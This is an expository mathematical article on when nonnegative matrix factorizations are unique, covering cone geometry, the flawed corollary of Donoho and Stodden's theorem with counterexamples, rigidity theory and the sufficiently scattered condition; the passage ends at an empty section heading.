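# Nonnegativity and the uniqueness of sparse and nonnegative matrix factorizations

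## What does it mean for a matrix factorization to be identifiable?

A matrix factorization writes a table of data as the product of two other tables, in the hope that these are easier to understand than the data. Let each column of a matrix X hold one data point, such as an image, a document or a chemical sample. If X = WH, then each data point x equals Wh, where h is the matching column of H. The columns of W, called atoms, are patterns shared across the data set, and W is called the dictionary. The vector h, called the data point's code, lists how much of each atom the point contains. In nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), neither W nor H has a negative entry, so atoms can add up but never cancel. Chemists and remote-sensing researchers used the idea in the 1990s to separate the spectra of mixed substances, according to the survey *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data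 Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018).

NMF became famous through Lee and Seung (1999), *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, which approximated 2,429 photographs of faces, each 19 × 19 pixels, with 49 nonnegative atoms. Many of the atoms looked like parts of a face, such as mouths and noses, in several versions. Principal component analysis, which lets entries take either sign, produced ghostly whole faces from the same photographs. If a different set of 49 nonnegative atoms rebuilds the photographs equally well, the data give no reason to prefer the mouths and noses, and we can't conclude that NMF found the parts of which faces consist. Qi, van der Heijden and Prins (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models*, ask whether the factors are the only interpretation of the data or whether alternatives exist.

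### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Without constraints, alternatives always exist. Let r be the number of atoms and take any invertible r × r matrix Q. Since QQ⁻¹ is the identity,

X = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H),

so the dictionary WQ with the codes Q⁻¹H fits exactly as well as W with H. With 49 atoms, Q has 2,401 entries, and one can vary all of them a little without changing a single pixel of WH.

Some of this freedom is harmless. If Q is a permutation matrix, it only reorders the atoms. If Q is diagonal with positive entries, it only rescales them, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves the product unchanged. Apart from these, their combinations, and sign flips (which nonnegative factors exclude), every Q blends atoms together, which makes them harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues give an example from topic modeling, where the atoms are topics and the data points are documents.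 They compare five topics that two methods extracted from 1,683 news articles. A classic method with no known identifiability guarantee put words from a General Motors strike and a school shooting in Arkansas into one topic, while a method designed to guarantee identifiability kept the two stories apart. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison illustrates the harm but does not measure it.

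The formal definition forgives order and scale and nothing else. In the version of Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, an exact factorization X = WH with r atoms is identifiable, or essentially unique, if every other exact nonnegative factorization with r atoms has the form

W′ = WΠD and H′ = D⁻¹ΠᵀH,

where Π is a permutation matrix and D is diagonal with positive entries. For other constraints the definition is the same with "nonnegative" replaced. Identifiability therefore belongs to a model and not to a data matrix alone. One can also add a criterion for choosing among exact factorizations, and Fu and colleagues stress that the same data can be identifiable under one criterion and not under another.

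Q accounts for every alternative factorization when the number of atoms, r, equals the rank of X. The atoms of any exact factorization are then a basis of the space that the data span, and an invertible matrix connects any two bases. This argument fails when r exceeds the rank. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a 4 × 4 matrix R of rank 3, with rows 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011. R can be factored as R·I or as I·R, where I is the identity, but no invertible Q turns I into R, because R is singular.

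### What nonnegativity rules out

Nonnegativity helps because it rules out any Q for which the dictionary WQ or the codes Q⁻¹H have a negative entry. A Q that adds atoms together keeps the dictionary nonnegative, but its inverse has negative entries, which can make the codes negative. A Q that subtracts atoms can produce negative entries in the dictionary itself.

In a small example with three-pixel images, one atom, (1, 0, 1), lights the first and third pixels, and the other, (0, 1, 1), lights the second and third. The two data images are (2, 1, 3), which is twice the first atom plus the second, and (1, 2, 3), which is the first atom plus twice the second. We can now change the second atom by adding or subtracting half of the first, while keeping the first unchanged.

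| Dictionary | First atom | Second atom | Code of (2, 1, 3) | Code of (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Half the first atom added to the second | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Half the first atom subtracted from the second | (1, 0, 1) | (−0.5, 1, 0.5) | (2.5, 1) | (2, 2) |

All three rows reproduce both images exactly. Nonnegativity rules out the subtraction, which needs a pixel of brightness −0.5, and it rules out smaller subtractions for the same reason. But it allows the addition, so this factorization is not identifiable. The two images don't determine whether the second part lights two pixels or three.

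More data can remove this ambiguity. If the data also include the image (0, 1, 1), which is the second atom by itself, its code in the blended dictionary would be (−0.5, 1). The negative entry rules out that blend, and any smaller blend of this kind is ruled out for the same reason. The mirror-image blend, which adds some of the second atom to the first, remains possible until the data also include (1, 0, 1).

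With all four images, the factorization is unique up to order and scale. The first two rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the first two rows of WQ are Q itself, and Q must be nonnegative. The two new images have codes (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the columns of Q⁻¹ appear among the new codes, and Q⁻¹ must be nonnegative too. If Q has rows (a, b) and (c, d), its inverse has rows (d, −b) and (−c, a), all divided by ad − bc. If ad − bc is positive, b and c must be zero. If it is negative, a and d must be zero. Either way, Q only reorders and rescales the columns of W. Laurberg and colleagues quote the general lemma that a nonnegative matrix of any size has a nonnegative inverse only if it is a scaled permutation.

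For the case where the rank and the number of atoms r are both 2, Gillis and Rajkó state a necessary and sufficient condition for a nonnegative factorization to be unique: each atom must be positive in some coordinate where the other is zero, and each must be used at some data point where the other is not. They know of no such condition for larger r.

### The same problem as a picture

The cone of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums with nonnegative weights. If the vectors are linearly independent, the cone is called simplicial. For example, the cone of three vectors that don't all lie in one plane is a three-sided pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base. The nonnegative orthant, the set of vectors with no negative coordinate, is the simplicial cone of the unit vectors along the coordinate axes. In three dimensions it looks like the corner of a room.

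Nonnegative codes mean that every data point lies in the cone of the atoms. Nonnegative atoms mean that this cone lies inside the orthant. NMF is then the problem of fitting a simplicial cone around the data and inside the orthant, which is how Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, described it before proving the first well-known uniqueness theorem for NMF. The factorization is identifiable if exactly one such cone fits. (When r exceeds the rank of X, the atoms need not be independent, and this clean picture needs amending.)

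Rescaling vectors does not change the cone they generate, so one can scale every data point and atom until its entries sum to one. In three dimensions, this slices the pyramid with a plane. The orthant becomes a large triangle, the data become dots inside it, and the task is to draw a triangle that contains the dots and stays inside the large one. With two atoms, the triangles become segments. In the worked example, the two images lie one third and two thirds of the way along the segment joining the true atoms, and the orthant ends at those atoms. Any two points can serve as the dictionary if one lies in the first third of the segment and the other in the last third. After rescaling, the blended atom (0.5, 1, 1.5) coincides with the second image.

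Factorizations of real tables can also fail to be unique. Qi and colleagues use a survey table that crosses five levels of self-rated health with gender. Men make up 54.8% of the people in very good health and 37.9% of those in very bad health, with the other levels in between. If we model each level as a mixture of two hidden groups, the groups could be 60% and 30% male, or one could be entirely male and the other entirely female. Both pairs fit the table perfectly but describe the population very differently.

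Slack between the data and the walls of the orthant can let a second cone enclose the data. Donoho and Stodden argue that strictly positive data never have a unique factorization, because tilting each axis slightly toward the diagonal gives another cone that still encloses all the points. That argument works when there are as many atoms as coordinates. With fewer atoms, the relevant walls are those of the slice of the orthant that lies in the data's subspace. Laurberg and colleagues give a 6 × 6 matrix of rank 3 that has no zero entries but only one NMF with three atoms.

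Dual cones relate these cones to Q. The dual of a cone consists of all vectors whose inner product with every vector in the cone is nonnegative. In the plane, the cone generated by (1, 0) and (1, 1) spans 45 degrees, and its dual, generated by (0, 1) and (1, −1), spans 135 degrees. If one cone contains another, the larger cone's dual lies inside the smaller cone's dual. The orthant is its own dual.

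If q is a column of Q, the new atom Wq is nonnegative exactly when q has a nonnegative inner product with every row of W, that is, when q lies in the dual of the cone generated by those rows. The new codes Q⁻¹H are nonnegative exactly when the old codes all lie in the cone generated by Q's columns. The columns of a permissible Q therefore generate a simplicial cone that contains the codes and lies inside the dual of the cone generated by the rows of W. When r equals the rank of X, the factorization is identifiable if and only if the orthant is the only such cone. Laurberg and colleagues prove the equivalent statement with the roles of the two factors exchanged. In the example with two images, the rows of W generate the whole quadrant, which is its own dual, but the codes (2, 1) and (1, 2) generate only a narrow cone in the middle of it.

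### Three settings

How much nonnegativity helps make a factorization unique depends on what else is fixed. In standard NMF, both factors are nonnegative, so the cone generated by the atoms must contain the data and lie within the nonnegative orthant.

Sometimes the dictionary W is known and only the nonnegative codes are missing, so there is no ambiguity from Q. If the atoms are linearly independent, each data point has at most one code. Uniqueness can fail when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the data has dimensions. Some nonzero vectors v then satisfy Wv = 0, so h + v reproduces the same data point as h. The nonnegative code h is unique if every such v makes some coefficient of h + v negative.

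The weakest setting is semi-nonnegative factorization (semi-NMF), in which one learns a dictionary whose entries may take either sign, and only the codes must be nonnegative. Nothing then limits the size of the cone that the atoms generate. Any larger cone around a cone that works will also work, so there are infinitely many possible dictionaries, as Donoho and Stodden observed. In the three-pixel example, the subtraction that failed because of a brightness of −0.5 is now allowed, even with all four images in the data. Requiring each code to sum to one does not restore uniqueness. Vu Thanh (2024), in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations*, gives an explicit family of alternatives that push the atoms outward, and concludes that the model is never identifiable without some further requirement.

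Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) belong to this last setting. An SAE is a network with one hidden layer, trained to reconstruct another model's internal activations from a few active hidden units, or latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that the usual activation functions keep the nonzero latents positive, while the learned dictionary may have entries of either sign and is normally far overcomplete. SAEs therefore add a sparsity constraint to semi-NMF, and because the dictionary is overcomplete, an invertible Q does not describe every alternative factorization.

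### Unique, computable, true

Uniqueness is easy to confuse with whether the factors can be computed. General NMF is a non-convex problem, and Ge and Zou (2015), in *Intersecting Faces*, remark that the many algorithms for it come with little guarantee, apart from provably correct ones for a restricted class called separable. Semi-NMF is easier to compute, but its factors are not unique. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove that an algorithm can find an exact semi-NMF with the fewest possible atoms in polynomial time. The answer it returns is one of infinitely many valid ones.

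The other property is truth. If nonnegative causes generated the data by addition, and the factorization is unique, then the factors are those causes up to order and scale. But uniqueness doesn't show that the data were generated this way. Laurberg and colleagues build pictures from a man, a dog and the sun, and point out that where the man and the dog overlap, a real photograph shows only one of them, not the sum of their brightnesses. An additive model of such photographs is therefore slightly wrong, even if its factorization is unique.

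Work on neural networks has its own names for this distinction. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a model statistically identifiable if all its optimal solutions give the same representation up to a simple transformation, and structurally identifiable if that representation matches the hidden factors behind the data. Researchers can roughly check statistical identifiability by training twice and comparing the results. Matching results don't prove it, since an optimizer might keep finding the same one of many equally good solutions. But if two runs fit equally well and yield different dictionaries, at most one of them can have found the true dictionary.

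## When is an exact nonnegative factorization unique?

Donoho and Stodden looked for data contained in only one simplicial cone within the nonnegative orthant. They compared data that lie away from the orthant's walls with data that touch them.

### Data inside the orthant and data at its walls

Their argument about strictly positive data, which tilts each axis toward the diagonal, is easy to make exact. We can scale each data point so that its p coordinates sum to one. If ε is the smallest scaled entry and 0 < δ < ε, we can replace the unit vector eⱼ along each axis with eⱼ + δ1, where 1 is the vector of ones. Every scaled data point x is then a sum of the new vectors with positive weights xⱼ − δ/(1 + pδ). Each δ gives a different dictionary, so infinitely many dictionaries fit the data exactly.

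This argument does not apply to the 6 × 6 example of Laurberg and colleagues, because the example has fewer atoms than pixels. It belongs to a family with three atoms, in which both the codes and the rows of W are the six arrangements of 1, α and 0. Every entry of the data is at least α². The NMF is unique for α = 0.1 and α = 0.3 but not for 0.5 or 0.7. The alternative factorization comes from a matrix Q with −1/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 elsewhere, which turns the row (α, 1, 0) into (2 − α, 2α − 1, 2α + 2)/3. The middle entry is negative when α is below 0.5, so Q gives a nonnegative alternative only when α is at least 0.5.

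For data that touch the walls, Donoho and Stodden consider what they call the ice-cream cone, the set of vectors x with

x₁ + … + xₚ ≥ √(p − 1) ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This is a round cone centered on the diagonal of the orthant. It touches each wall along a single ray, on which one coordinate is zero and the others are equal, and it leaves the regions near the axes empty. Even so, the orthant itself is the only simplicial cone that contains the ice-cream cone and lies inside the orthant.

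The proof uses dual cones, because taking duals reverses inclusion. The dual of the ice-cream cone is a wider round cone, the set of vectors ξ with ξ₁ + … + ξₚ ≥ ‖ξ‖. It contains the orthant, and its surface meets the orthant only along the p axes, because the sum of nonnegative numbers equals the square root of the sum of their squares only if at most one is nonzero. Suppose a simplicial cone Γ lies between the ice-cream cone and the orthant. Its dual Γ* lies between the orthant and the wider round cone, so it contains every axis. A vector on the surface of a round cone is never a sum of vectors in the cone that point in other directions, so each axis must be a generator of Γ*. Since Γ* has only p generators, it is the orthant, and so is Γ.

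If the cone of the data contains the ice-cream cone, the NMF with p atoms is thus unique, but uninteresting because each atom is a single pixel. The idea of containing a round cone proved more useful in later work. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) lists it among the forerunners of its own uniqueness condition, and the sufficiently scattered condition (covered in the next section) requires the codes to surround a cone of the same shape.

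### Pictures made of parts

To get atoms larger than a pixel, Donoho and Stodden turned to pictures of an object with P moving parts, each of which can take A positions. The dictionary has r = AP atoms, one for each part in each position. They set three rules:

- **R1, generative model:** every image is a sum of atoms with nonnegative weights.
- **R2, separability:** every atom has a private pixel, which no other atom lights.
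- **R3, complete factorial sampling:** the data include all Aᴾ combinations of positions, and each image shows every part in exactly one position.

Their theorem states that only one simplicial cone with r generators contains all the images and lies in the part of the orthant that the true atoms span. They conclude as a corollary that any NMF with r atoms recovers the true atoms up to order and scale.

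They tested this on Swimmer, a synthetic library of 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each image shows a stick figure with a 12-pixel torso and four 6-pixel limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions, but ghosts of the torso appeared in several of the atoms. This did not surprise Donoho and Stodden, because their rules don't cover a part that never moves.

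Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, explain the ghosts. Every Swimmer image shows the left arm in exactly one of four positions, so if we add the torso to all four left-arm atoms, every image gets exactly one torso. The same works for any other limb, and we can also split the torso among the limbs in any proportion. Swimmer therefore has infinitely many NMFs with 16 atoms, and a better algorithm could not determine where the torso belongs.

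This is already a problem for the corollary. A dictionary that includes the torso in the left arm satisfies all three rules, because R2 requires only one private pixel per atom. This problem does not affect the theorem, because moving the torso to another limb changes the space that the atoms span.

### A counterexample with four pixels

The corollary can fail without a torso too. Take two parts with two positions each, and let each position light one pixel. The four possible images are the columns of

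| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, position 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Part 1, position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Part 2, position 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Part 2, position 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Call this matrix X. It is the 4 × 4 matrix from the previous section with its rows in another order, and Pan and Doshi-Velez use it, with an extra row of zeros, against Donoho and Stodden. The intended factorization is X = I·X, in which each atom is one part in one position. But X = X·I is also an NMF with four atoms, and its atoms are the four complete images. All three rules hold, and yet NMF cannot distinguish parts from whole figures. (The four images are linearly dependent, since images 1 and 4 have the same sum as images 2 and 3. Their cone is therefore not simplicial if we insist on independent generators, as Donoho and Stodden's definition does not. The corollary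 fails in either case.)

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. For each atom, the proof requires r − 1 linearly independent data points on the face of the true cone where that atom has weight zero. Donoho and Stodden try to construct these points by averaging, for each of the other atoms, the images on the face that contain it. They state that this average is zero at the private pixels of all the remaining atoms, which would make the averages independent. This is false because every image shows every part in some position. At the private pixels of an atom from a different part, the average is 1/A, or 1/(A − 1) if that part is the one with a position missing on this face.

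In every image, the weights of each part's positions add up to one. In any linear combination of images, these totals are therefore equal across the P parts, which gives P − 1 equations. The proof requires the images on a face to span all r − 1 of its dimensions, but because of these equations they span only r − 1 − (P − 1) = r − P. In the 4 × 4 example, each face contains only two images, and the proof requires three independent ones. In Swimmer without the torso, the images on a face span 12 dimensions, and the proof requires 15. Adding positions doesn't reduce the shortfall, which is P − 1 for every A.

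Pan and Doshi-Velez restate the theorem with the added condition A > 2, but they neither locate the faulty step in the original proof nor prove the new version. A simple count shows that the condition is the right one. Suppose we keep only one private pixel for each of the 16 limb positions in Swimmer. This leaves a 16 × 256 table with four ones in each column, or 1,024 in all. An NMF of this table is a sum of 16 pieces, each an atom multiplied by its row of H. No piece can be positive where the table has a zero, because no other piece could cancel it. A piece that includes several pixels can therefore be positive only in images where all of those pixels are lit.

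| Private pixels in the piece | Most ones it can cover in Swimmer | Most ones it can cover in the 4 × 4 example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 | – |
| 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 | – |

Sixteen pieces can cover 1,024 ones only if each covers 64, so each piece must be a single limb position across all the images that show it. In the 4 × 4 example, four pieces must cover eight ones, and pieces with one pixel cover no more ones than pieces with two, which allows the second factorization. In general, a piece with k pixels covers at most k·Aᴾ⁻ᵏ ones. If A is at least 3, this is less than Aᴾ⁻¹ whenever k is 2 or more, and the codes are unique. The atoms are then unique too, unless all the positions of some part include the same pixel, as they do when the torso is included with a limb. Pan and Doshi-Velez identify the same exception.

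Unusually, these image families need more atoms than the rank of the data. Swimmer without its torso, for example, has rank 13 but needs 16 atoms. This kind of gap also matters for how hard an NMF is to compute.

### What survives of the theorem

Donoho and Stodden's argument works if we assume what they tried to prove. The NMF is unique if every atom has a private pixel and every face contains r − 1 linearly independent data points. These assumptions also make the rank of the data equal to r, so every alternative factorization has factors WQ and Q⁻¹H for some invertible Q.

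At the private pixels, W is the identity matrix up to scaling, so WQ can be nonnegative only if Q is. Every code must be a nonnegative combination of Q's columns. If a code has a zero in position j, every column of Q that contributes to it must have a zero there too, since nonnegative numbers cannot cancel. It takes at least r − 1 such columns to produce r − 1 independent codes with a zero in position j, so row j of Q has r − 1 zeros and one nonzero entry. Because this holds for every j, Q only reorders and rescales the atoms. Gillis and Rajkó prove a finer version, with the roles of the factors exchanged, that can show one component is unique even if others are not.

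For Swimmer without the torso, adding all the figures with one limb missing would be enough. The difference between a complete figure and the same figure without its left arm is the left arm alone in one position, so the images on each face would span all r − 1 dimensions.

A stronger assumption is that both factors are separable, meaning that each atom has a private pixel and also appears alone in some data point. Uniqueness follows immediately because the unit vectors are among the codes. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) derives a uniqueness criterion for tensors, which are tables with any number of indices. The criterion establishes uniqueness for some sparse tensors that earlier criteria don't cover, but for matrices it reduces to separability of both factors.

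### Components that contain one another

All of these conditions are sufficient for uniqueness. A simple necessary condition is that no atom's support (the set of positions where it is nonzero) contains another atom's support. The rows of H must satisfy the same condition.

To see why, suppose that the support of atom w₁ contains that of atom w₂, and let h₁ and h₂ be the matching rows of H. For a small enough positive ε, the vector w₁ − εw₂ has no negative entry, and

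w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ = (w₁ − εw₂)h₁ + w₂(h₂ + εh₁),

so the right-hand side is another NMF of the same data. The argument for the rows of H is the same. This explains why giving Swimmer's torso an atom of its own, the seventeenth, would not make the NMF unique. The torso appears in every image, so the support of its row in H contains the supports of all the others.

With two atoms, the support condition is the necessary and sufficient condition from the previous section, and it makes both factors separable. With three atoms, it is not sufficient. Laurberg and colleagues, who state the condition in terms of rows and call it "boundary close," give a counterexample with the atoms (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), each of which appears alone in the data. No atom's support contains another's, but the three single pixels can also serve as atoms.

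If we add a fourth pixel in which the three atoms have brightness 3, 1 and 1, the NMF becomes unique. The alternative with single-pixel atoms would need those atoms to have brightnesses a, b and c in the fourth pixel such that b + c = 3, a + c = 1 and a + b = 1. This forces a to be −1/2, which nonnegativity rules out. All three original atoms are nonzero in the fourth pixel, yet adding it made the factorization unique, so the pattern of zeros alone is not enough to judge uniqueness.

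Laurberg and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition. It requires separable codes, meaning that each atom appears alone in some data point, and a dictionary W that satisfies the support condition. It also requires that the components can be numbered so that, for each n below r, W has r − n rows that have a zero in component n and are linearly independent in the components after n. With three atoms, this means two rows with a zero in component 1 that are independent in components 2 and 3, and one row with a zero in component 2 but not in component 3. The four-pixel example doesn't meet this condition, because each component is zero in only one row, so the condition is not necessary.

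This result covers the repaired theorem above once the factors are exchanged. Laurberg and colleagues describe it as a stronger version of Donoho and Stodden's theorem, but it does not apply to the factorial image families, whose faces lack the independent points it requires. Their paper also contains the 4 × 4 counterexample, which they use to make a different point.

Real data are never exact, so it matters whether uniqueness survives small errors. Laurberg and colleagues prove that if the exact factorization is unique and the noise is small enough, the best nonnegative approximation to the noisy data has factors as close as one likes to the true ones. The theorem doesn't specify how small the noise must be. In their experiment with pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, random noise made the recovered pictures gradually noisier. Errors that removed the double brightness where the man and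 the dog overlap had a more abrupt effect. Once their norm exceeded 2.5, the atoms became the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself.

### Can the factors move?

Krone and Kubjas (2019), in *Uniqueness of nonnegative matrix factorizations by rigidity theory*, start from the more local question of whether the factors can change slightly without changing their product. They adapt rigidity theory, which determines whether a framework of bars and joints can flex. They assume that the number of atoms r equals the rank of the data.

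A small change replaces W with W(I + tD) and H with approximately (I − tD)H, where D is an r × r matrix and t is a small positive number. If D is diagonal, the change only rescales the components. Positive entries of W and H stay positive when t is small, so only the zeros restrict D, each by one linear inequality. Krone and Kubjas call the NMF infinitesimally rigid if only diagonal matrices D satisfy all the inequalities.

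D has r² − r off-diagonal entries, and the inequalities must force all of them to be zero. Forcing one number to be zero takes two inequalities, x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, and forcing r² − r numbers to be zero takes at least r² − r + 1. An infinitesimally rigid NMF must therefore have at least that many zeros in W and H together, which is 7 for three atoms and 13 for four. If W and H are both the 3 × 3 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, they satisfy the support condition but have only six zeros in total. Krone and Kubjas show that their product has other NMFs arbitrarily close to this one.

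They also prove that when an infinitesimally rigid NMF has exactly r² − r + 1 zeros, the fewest it can have, the data matrix is strictly positive, a case Donoho and Stodden set aside. For four atoms and 5 × 5 data, they find 15 essentially different ways to place 13 zeros that satisfy both the count and support conditions, and construct a rigid example for each.

Rigidity excludes other factorizations nearby, but one may still exist far away. The three-pixel example of Laurberg and colleagues is infinitesimally rigid, but single pixels are also a valid dictionary. Krone and Kubjas prove that one can always eliminate such distant alternatives by adding at most r strictly positive rows to W and at most r strictly positive columns to H. The fourth pixel, with brightness 3, 1 and 1, is such a row.

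A unique NMF can have fewer than r² − r + 1 zeros. Krone and Kubjas construct one with four atoms and only 12 zeros. One of its atoms can move along a line without violating any of the inequalities, which describe only the first-order effect of a change. But moving the atom in either direction leaves a data point outside the cone because of the second-order effect. They show that such exceptions require special linear dependences among the inequalities. A unique NMF must therefore satisfy the support condition and have either r² − r + 1 zeros or these dependences.

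Krone and Kubjas did not know which of the two alternatives holds for factors that satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition. The answer follows from a remark by Gillis and Rajkó that the condition forces at least r − 1 zeros in every column of W, and likewise in every row of H. If both factors satisfy it, they have at least 2r(r − 1) zeros in total, which is more than r² − r + 1 for r ≥ 2.

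## What is the sufficiently scattered condition, and why is it enough?

The cone of separable codes fills the whole nonnegative orthant. The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) is weaker and only requires the cone of the codes to contain a round cone inside the orthant. If both factors meet the SSC, the NMF is still unique.

### The two parts of the condition

In the version used by Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, a code matrix H with r components satisfies the SSC if it meets two requirements:

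- **Containment:** the cone of the codes contains every vector x with x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖.
- **Contact:** if a vector q has a nonnegative inner product with every code, and q₁ + … + qᵣ = ‖q‖, then q points along a coordinate axis.

The vectors in the containment part form Donoho and Stodden's ice-cream cone, but in the r-dimensional space of codes rather than the space of pixels. Each row of a dictionary W also has r entries, so the SSC can be applied to the rows, and W satisfies it if they do.

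The factor √(r − 1) makes this cone touch each wall of the orthant along a single ray. On a wall, only r − 1 coordinates can be nonzero, so their sum reaches √(r − 1) times the length of the vector only when they are all equal. If we scale the codes to sum to one, the orthant becomes a simplex (a triangle when r = 3) and the round cone becomes the ball inscribed in it, which touches each wall at the wall's center.

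The contact part excludes borderline cases. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) proves that this part is equivalent to a simpler condition, that the surface of the codes' cone meets the round cone only at the centers of the walls. Fu and colleagues and Vu Thanh use a slightly weaker version, which requires that no orthogonal matrix other than a permutation generates a cone containing all the codes.

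With two components, the round cone is the whole quadrant, so the SSC is the same as separability. With more components, the SSC is much weaker than separability, because the inscribed ball extends only 1/(r − 1) of the way from the center of the simplex to each corner. The ball fills 60% of the simplex for r = 3, 30% for r = 4 and about 0.06% for r = 10.

The condition is harder to meet at the orthant's walls than one would guess from these volumes. Where the ball touches a wall, its only tangent plane is the wall itself. A flat-sided cone that contains the ball and stays inside the orthant must therefore have an (r − 1)-dimensional face in that wall, and generating that face takes at least r − 1 linearly independent codes. Each wall is where one component is zero, so every component must be absent from at least r − 1 codes.

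### A worked example

The six arrangements of 1, α and 0, which Laurberg and colleagues used as codes, show where the condition begins to fail. Scaled to sum to 1, their entries become 1/(1 + α), α/(1 + α) and 0, and the six points are the vertices of a hexagon inside the triangle. Three of the hexagon's sides lie on the triangle's sides, and the other three cut off its corners. The cut near the first corner lies on the line where the first coordinate equals 1/(1 + α).

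The point of the inscribed circle nearest that corner has first coordinate 2/3. The hexagon therefore contains the circle if 1/(1 + α) is at least 2/3, that is, if α is at most 1/2. At α = 1/2, the cuts touch the circle at three extra points, so the contact condition fails even though the hexagon still contains the circle. The SSC holds for every α below 1/2, while separability holds only at α = 0.

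| α | Largest coordinate of a scaled code | Separable? | SSC? | Is the NMF unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | no | no | no |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | no | no | no |

The last column refers to the 6 × 6 data matrix in which the rows of W are the same six vectors as the codes. The previous section showed that a second factorization exists once α reaches 1/2. The theorem below proves that there is none for any smaller α, so in this example the factorization is unique exactly when the SSC holds.

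### The two-factor theorem

Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited* (2014) that if X = WH is an exact NMF with r = rank(X) components, and both W and H satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition, then the factorization is unique up to the order and scale of the components.

Fu and colleagues explain the idea geometrically. An alternative factorization multiplies the codes by Q⁻¹, which can rotate, enlarge or shrink the region they occupy. Rotating or enlarging a well-scattered region pushes some codes out of the nonnegative orthant. Shrinking it enlarges the region occupied by the rows of W, which pushes some of those rows out instead.

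Determinants turn this picture into a short proof. Because r equals the rank, every alternative has the form WQ and Q⁻¹H.

1. The new dictionary is nonnegative, so each column q of Q has a nonnegative inner product with every row of W. Taking duals reverses inclusion, so the containment part for W implies that the entries of q sum to at least ‖q‖. In the same way, the containment part for H implies that the entries of each row of Q⁻¹ sum to at least the length of that row.
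2. We can rescale the new atoms until every column of Q sums to one. The columns then have length at most one. Since the absolute value of a determinant is never larger than the product of the column lengths, |det Q| ≤ 1.
3. If the columns of Q sum to one, so do the columns of Q⁻¹. The entries of Q⁻¹ therefore add up to r, and its r row sums average one. Positive numbers that average one have a product of at most one. The row lengths are no larger than the row sums, so |det Q⁻¹| ≤ 1 as well.
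4. The two determinants multiply to one, so both have absolute value exactly one and none of the inequalities has any slack. Each column of Q then has both sum and length equal to one. The contact part for W forces it to be a unit vector, and Q is a permutation matrix.

The proof uses the contact part for only one of the two factors. It also shows why the version with orthogonal matrices is enough. The determinant bound holds with equality, which makes Q orthogonal, so the condition only needs to exclude orthogonal matrices that are not permutations.

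*Convex Efficient Coding* notes that the earlier scattering results in general give sufficient conditions, and this theorem does too. Its condition is not necessary, because in the four-pixel example from the previous section the NMF is unique even though each of the three atoms is zero in only one pixel, and the SSC would require two. The theorem also doesn't replace the repaired version of Donoho and Stodden's result. That version has a weaker requirement than the SSC on the codes (r − 1 independent codes on each wall) but a stronger one on the dictionary (a private pixel for every atom).

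### How often does it hold?

Fu and colleagues tested the SSC on random matrices of 500 codes, with exponentially distributed entries and zeros in random places. As they varied the number of components and the share of zeros, the matrices switched abruptly between almost always satisfying the condition and almost never satisfying it. They also report a rule of thumb from Huang and colleagues that random codes satisfy the SSC with very high probability if each component is absent from r − 1 of them.

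Having r − 1 zeros per component is often not enough to satisfy the SSC. With three components, that means two codes on each wall. The SSC requires the midpoint of each wall to lie between its codes, but two random codes fall on opposite sides of the midpoint only half the time, so the chance that all three walls meet this requirement is about 1/8. With ten codes on each wall, the chance that all ten land on the same side of a given wall's midpoint is 1 in 512, so the requirement rarely fails. It is safer to treat r − 1 zeros per component as the minimum and to look for several times that number.

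The sufficiently scattered condition (SSC) is more likely to hold with more data points. Gillis and Luce generated codes with k nonzero entries in random positions, using either 5r or 10r codes. The matrices with 10r codes satisfied the SSC more often, and at larger values of k. With 5r codes, the SSC sometimes failed even when each code had only one nonzero entry, because some component didn't appear in any code.

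*Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) cites a theoretical result in the same direction. If one draws codes uniformly from the simplex, the chance of approximately meeting either condition rises with the number of codes, and the SSC is easier to meet than separability. The conditions are met only approximately because codes drawn this way almost never lie exactly on the walls, where a coordinate is zero. The paper also notes that a factor with more components than rows can never satisfy the SSC. Its rows span too few dimensions to surround the round cone, so the theorem does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries.

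### Checking the condition

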